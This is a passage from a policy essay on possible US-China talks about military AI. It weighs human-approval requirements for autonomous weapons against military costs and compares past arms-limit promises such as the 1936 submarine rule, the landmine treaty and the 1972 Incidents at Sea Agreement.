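Supporters of talks do not necessarily want a broad ban. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), an essay by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes that American and Chinese experts work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and that the talks expand to conventional weapons. Stokes and Remler want the two sides to discuss what happens if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or if one country's drone ship collides with the other's.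 If each side understood how the other's systems behave, it would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

They suggest starting from principles on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 and that 54 other countries support. They also address the objection that a deal would bind the United States more than China, which has a poor record of keeping agreements, such as a 2015 one on cybersecurity. They reply that American diplomats can speak with confidence because the United States already has a policy. This is a good reason to talk, but it does little to address compliance, because a clear American policy does not make a Chinese breach easier to detect. The objection is weaker against the measures they emphasize, because a country can share information about accidents without giving up a weapon.

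Researchers outside the United States are also interested in such steps. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, written by an American and a Chinese author, discusses what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) have also warned that AI in conventional forces can increase the risk of nuclear war, which a pledge limited to the launch decision does nothing to prevent.

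The strongest military objection is that if the United States and China promised to require human approval for each target, and one secretly broke the promise, the other could lose a war between them by keeping it. In a fight over Taiwan, both sides would expect heavy jamming, and drones that had to wait for approval would stop working where they were needed most. American planners also hope that large numbers of autonomous drones could offset China's advantages in ships and factories close to the battlefield.

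This objection is strong against requiring approval for every strike but much weaker against narrower limits. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, for example, would still let drones attack ships, radars and missile launchers, which would be the main targets in a war over Taiwan. The ban would be a greater military handicap in a land war like Ukraine's, where drones hunt individual soldiers. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That is plausible if the understanding covers only the decision to launch a major operation, but not if it covers the weapons used in one.

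### Promises that armies kept and broke

Earlier limits on weapons suggest that military cost matters more than how easily others can see a breach.

| Promise | Military cost of keeping it | Could others see a breach? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines must not sink merchant ships before getting the crews to safety (1936) | Very high | Yes | Germany and the United States abandoned it in the Second World War |
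| No lasers designed to blind people (1995) | Low | Usually | No army has openly used one in war |
| No anti-personnel landmines (1997) | Low for most members, higher for those bordering Russia | Usually | Five members near Russia left in 2025 and 2026 |
| People decide on nuclear use (2022 onward) | Very low | No | No known breach |

The submarine rule is the closest parallel to requiring human approval, because it restricted how navies could use a weapon without banning the weapon. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship lost its main advantage and could be rammed or shelled. The rule failed even though everyone could see the sinkings. The United States had accepted it in peacetime but ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

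The landmine treaty lasted longer because most of its members had little use for mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left only after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made them fear that they would be attacked too. They withdrew openly, under the treaty's procedure, so their neighbors had warning, whereas a state that abandoned a pledge on military AI by changing a software setting would give none.

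Rules for chance encounters have a better record than rules for battle. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of each other and not simulate attacks. Both navies could see most breaches for themselves, and their officers met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement did not require either side to give up weapons, and it remained in force for the rest of the Cold War. The United States and China could write similar rules for uncrewed vessels, such as a minimum distance from the other's warships and a ban on answering a warning shot with automatic fire. The ban would narrow the directive's exemption for uncrewed vessels, but only in peacetime, when American admirals would lose little by accepting it.
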